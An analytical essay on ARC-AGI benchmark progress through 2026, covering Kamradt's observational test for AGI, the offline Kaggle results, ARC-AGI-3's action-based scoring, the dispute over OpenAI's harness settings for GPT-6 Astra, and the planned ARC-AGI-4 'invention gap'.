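Spending more on each puzzle explains less of the improvement. In March 2025, o3-preview was estimated to score about 4% at $200 a puzzle. In December, Knoop's review for ARC Prize (2025) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20. Extra spending could still raise a given model's score, and Poetiq's system added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at 38 times the cost. But later that month Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI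 optimization* (2025). That result was on the public set, where prior exposure is more of a concern. Even so, Poetiq scored higher than it had with Gemini at about a quarter of the price, which suggests the gain came more from a better underlying model than from heavier use of it.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives more of the credit to the software around the models. In March 2026 it called both grid tests effectively saturated, "largely thanks to these scaffolding approaches", but added that the models themselves had needed real breakthroughs. By the summer the scaffolding mattered less. Several commercial models listed under their own names in the foundation's 2026 table score above 90%, though companies may run similar scaffolding on their own servers.

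GPT-4.5's 0% supports Kamradt's premise if by "scaling up" he meant making pure LLMs larger, but the later scores count heavily against it if he meant reasoning models as well. He expected more computing to raise scores but not to close the gap. His announcement estimated that o3-preview might reach 15–20% at thousands of dollars a puzzle. The later scores alone don't prove that scale was enough, because the labs may have found new methods that they have not published.

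This uncertainty makes the "idea-constrained" claim hard to test. Once a system succeeds, almost any improvement in training can count as the missing new idea. The claim would have been easier to test if Kamradt had specified in advance which kinds of improvement would not count.

Kamradt's published position changed within ten months. Knoop wrote in his December 2025 review that engineering was now the main obstacle to accuracy on the first two tests, while efficiency still needed "science and ideas". *ARC Prize 2025*, which Kamradt co-wrote, repeated this assessment in January 2026. It argued that AI could reliably automate any kind of task, with "no new science needed", if the model had enough relevant knowledge and its answers could be checked. ARC-AGI-2 meets both conditions fairly well, because the public puzzles supply the knowledge and a solver can check a proposed rule against the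 example pairs.

### The offline competition

The Kaggle competition is a better test of whether efficiency needed new ideas, because it limits computing power. In 2025 each entry had 12 hours on four graphics processors to attempt 240 puzzles, at a cost of about $50. A team called NVARC won with 24.03% on the private evaluation set, far below the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

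NVARC openly relied on practice with similar puzzles. NVIDIA explains that large reasoning models could not run within the competition's limits, so the team did the demanding reasoning beforehand. It used larger models to generate a big collection of artificial ARC-style puzzles, then trained smaller models on them. During the competition, the smaller models adjusted to each new puzzle through test-time training. NVIDIA says that by then they "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns".

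A solver with no neural network shows that better methods could still raise the score cheaply. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It searches for short programs that account for the example pairs, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, slightly above MindsAI's result on the private one, and cost $0.000035 a puzzle, compared with about $0.20 for NVARC's 2025 entry. Combined with NVARC's solver, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That score is only loosely comparable with the 2025 results because the sets differ, but the two methods evidently solved some different puzzles.

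In 2026 the winning score jumped to 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the foundation announced the results on 4 December and that Yi-Chia Chen won, competing as Fields Model. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed 85%. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

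Chen's entry ran offline on the private set, so leaked puzzles are less likely to explain its score than the commercial models' scores, though practice on similar puzzles could still be a factor.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains Chen's method, which is the most important open question about the 2026 result. Chen may have used a much better version of NVARC's approach. By 2026 the strongest commercial models could solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so competitors could have used them to produce far better practice material for small models. If Chen did this, much of the jump would be due to the large labs' progress, and the low running cost would leave out most of the computing behind the result.

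The other possibility is that Chen found a new method, as Kamradt had hoped an outsider would. There is some evidence for this. Faisal reports that Chen also won money in the paper track, and the foundation's 2025 rules reserved paper prizes for conceptual progress. The winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can retrain Chen's system without any artificial puzzles and measure how much of the 91.25% score remains.

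## Kamradt's test for general intelligence and the pace of progress

Kamradt judges how close AI is to general intelligence by looking for problems that people can solve and machines can't. In his MLOps Community interview, he said "we probably don't have AGI" if people can still come up with such problems. He thinks we effectively have it once they no longer can.

He called this an "observational" definition. The foundation formally defines general intelligence as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, a definition he repeated for ARC Prize in September 2026. It is impossible to check every skill, but anyone can look for a counterexample.

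A single trick question is not enough, though. When the interviewer mentioned "strawberry", presumably because language models used to miscount its r's, Kamradt replied that one-off questions are easy to find, but it is much harder to find a kind of problem that yields something like 200 questions, enough to measure the gap. One failure may come from a quirk, such as processing words in chunks instead of letters, which a developer can fix without making the model any better at learning.

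### Ruling AGI out and ruling it in

A system that learned every skill as efficiently as people do would have no trouble with games that people work out in minutes, so a system that fails a well-made set of these games isn't AGI. ARC-AGI-3 provided such a set in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two completed it, while the best commercial model scored 0.5%. That conclusion about AGI holds only if the model's own limits caused the failure, and OpenAI later disputed that they did.

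Passing every existing test is much weaker evidence that AGI has arrived, because the right test may not exist yet. Tests have also become expensive to make. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation set up a game studio, wrote its own game engine and ran sessions with human testers three times a week. If a year went by without a new unsolved test, the reason could be a lack of money or imagination.

Physical tasks are also a problem for Kamradt's criterion. Most adults can cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a judge could score the result. Taken literally, the criterion implies that there is no AGI until a machine can do the same. One could limit the criterion to thinking, but many everyday skills mix thinking with perception and movement, so someone would have to decide which ones count. A model given a robot body might fail because of clumsy hands. A fairer version might have the model direct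 a person who does only what it tells them. The ARC-AGI tests don't resolve these problems. ARC-AGI-3's designers made it turn-based so that it would test reasoning and not reflexes, and a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model could cook dinner.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

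The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used, and takes the upper-median player, for example the third of five, as the baseline. If that player needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². A model that uses twice as many actions therefore scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. The total score is the average over all games.

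Squaring makes moderate inefficiency look worse than it is. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person achieves, although the foundation's launch announcement said "Humans score 100%" (ARC Prize (2026)). Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Commercial models play a different, hidden set, and the foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder, so the 48% is only a rough guide to how an average person would do on the hidden set.

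Only moves count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves, and the foundation reports the cost of that thinking separately.

### GPT-6 Astra

The foundation now tests some models in two ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it has selected. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the model developer's own memory features, such as preserving hidden reasoning between moves. The scores below are for the hidden games. The July figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

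| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's scores on the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The best score from any company rose less steeply, from 30.2%, because Anthropic had already passed Sol in July.

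In his post for the foundation on GPT-6 Astra, Kamradt found that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026) adds in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that this figure comes from a run with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, in which the model averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level.

By that measure Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did, but it was far less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people finish most games in a few minutes. Both of Astra's headline runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy.

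Kamradt's second finding is that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact "symbolic world models". It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. In a hypothetical game, a model might note that a blue block slides until it hits a wall and that the level ends when the block covers a red cell. It could then work out a route from these rules without using actions on trial and error.

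Outside researchers had already got older models to do something similar. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, software that has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against past play and use it to plan. In July they reported about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat generous, because the system replayed any game it scored below 80 on with a second model or setting and kept the better result. Still, the models evidently had much of the necessary ability before Astra came out. The foundation had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from such software would become part of the models themselves, as happened with chain of thought.

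Third, more reasoning made Astra cheaper to run. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Every move requires another call to the model, and a model that reasons more before moving needs fewer moves. More reasoning did not save money on the grid puzzles, where each attempt is a single answer.

With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference, and scores stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium to maximum effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

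### What counts as a fair harness

OpenAI had disputed the standard harness before Astra's release. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, scored 7.8% on small puzzle games. Bigio and Sanders attributed much of the low score to the harness. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

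OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so it argued that they better represent the model people use.

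The ARC Prize foundation had two reasons for preferring a common harness. The first was to make results comparable. Its testing policy tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy. The second was that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

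That experiment is good evidence against harnesses tailored to particular games, but OpenAI's two settings contain no strategy for any game. According to The Decoder, Chollet made the same distinction in his reply, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. He saw a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and the cost.

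The foundation's own principle of equal treatment supports OpenAI here, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago, and a model that loses its reasoning between moves has a harder task than they do. The adapter's drawback is that outsiders can't inspect the hidden reasoning it preserves.

The adapter score matters more for Kamradt's criterion, which is whether the games are hard for AI. Astra solved almost all of them using features available to any developer. The standard score is better for comparing companies, if both companies' scores come from the same harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the different harness in a footnote. According to the footnote, the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

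The December results are further evidence that memory matters. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 paper track by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed.

### Human parity and claims of AGI

OpenAI's launch post quotes Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He also called it the best model the foundation had tested and "a meaningful step change". These claims are about ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation said that a near-perfect score on it doesn't prove AGI, because its games are bounded and deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same result). Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

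AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes two executives who went further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The paper notes that neither specified a definition or a test. By Kamradt's criterion, Astra removed one important counterexample, but Huang and Brockman would still need to show that no others remain.

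The foundation's paper, which lists Kamradt on its development team, had been more sceptical in April. It said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach, and that even the latest reasoning models depended on human intelligence and coped poorly with unfamiliar domains. Five months later Astra handled unfamiliar games very well, which weakens the claim about reasoning models more than the claim about innovation.

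### How long each test lasted

Kamradt's criterion specifies a condition but no date. Turning it into a forecast requires knowing how quickly the remaining gaps are closing, which the lifespans of the three tests seem to indicate.

| Test | Released | High score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | o3-preview, 87.5%, December 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 89.2%, June 2026 | About 15 months |
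| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with adapter, 99.9%, September 2026 | Just over five months |

Each test lasted between a quarter and a third as long as the one before. If that continued, a model would solve the next one in under two months.

The pattern depends heavily on which result counts as the end of a test. On the standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 81.2% in December, more than eight months after release. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 20 months if the end point is GPT-6.2's 95.8%. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, and if only commercially available models count, ARC-AGI-1 lasted until GPT-5.2 reached 90% in December 2025, about six years after the test's release. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because the first two tests are scored by the number of puzzles solved and the third by squaring a ratio of actions.

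The tests' start dates make the comparison even harder. ARC-AGI-1 came out before anyone had built a reasoning model, and most of its five years passed before one existed. The later tests came out when reasoning models already existed and were improving quickly. These tests may have lasted less time because one breakthrough was spreading to new kinds of problems, rather than because breakthroughs were arriving faster.

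Far more people also worked on the later tests. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. The two Kaggle competitions in 2026 attracted 8,466 teams, and the foundation awarded nearly $1 million.

The lifespans do pose a practical problem for the foundation, because it plans to release a new version roughly once a year and a model nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in less than half that time.

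### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

The foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

Invention does not fit Kamradt's criterion well, because the earlier tests used problems that ordinary people can solve without training, while important inventions usually come from exceptional people after years of study. ARC-AGI-4 could ask for small inventions that most people manage in minutes, such as finding a use for an unfamiliar tool. A model that failed would then lack an ability that ordinary people have. But if the test required ideas that only exceptional people produce, a model could fail it and still match almost everyone, so failure would no longer rule out human-level intelligence.

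AI has already produced results at the exceptional end. The foundation's team pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The team said AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The designers of ARC-AGI-4 therefore need a score that distinguishes inventing an idea from searching thoroughly for one. They can't mark a new idea right or wrong as they would a grid, because nobody can write the answer key in advance.
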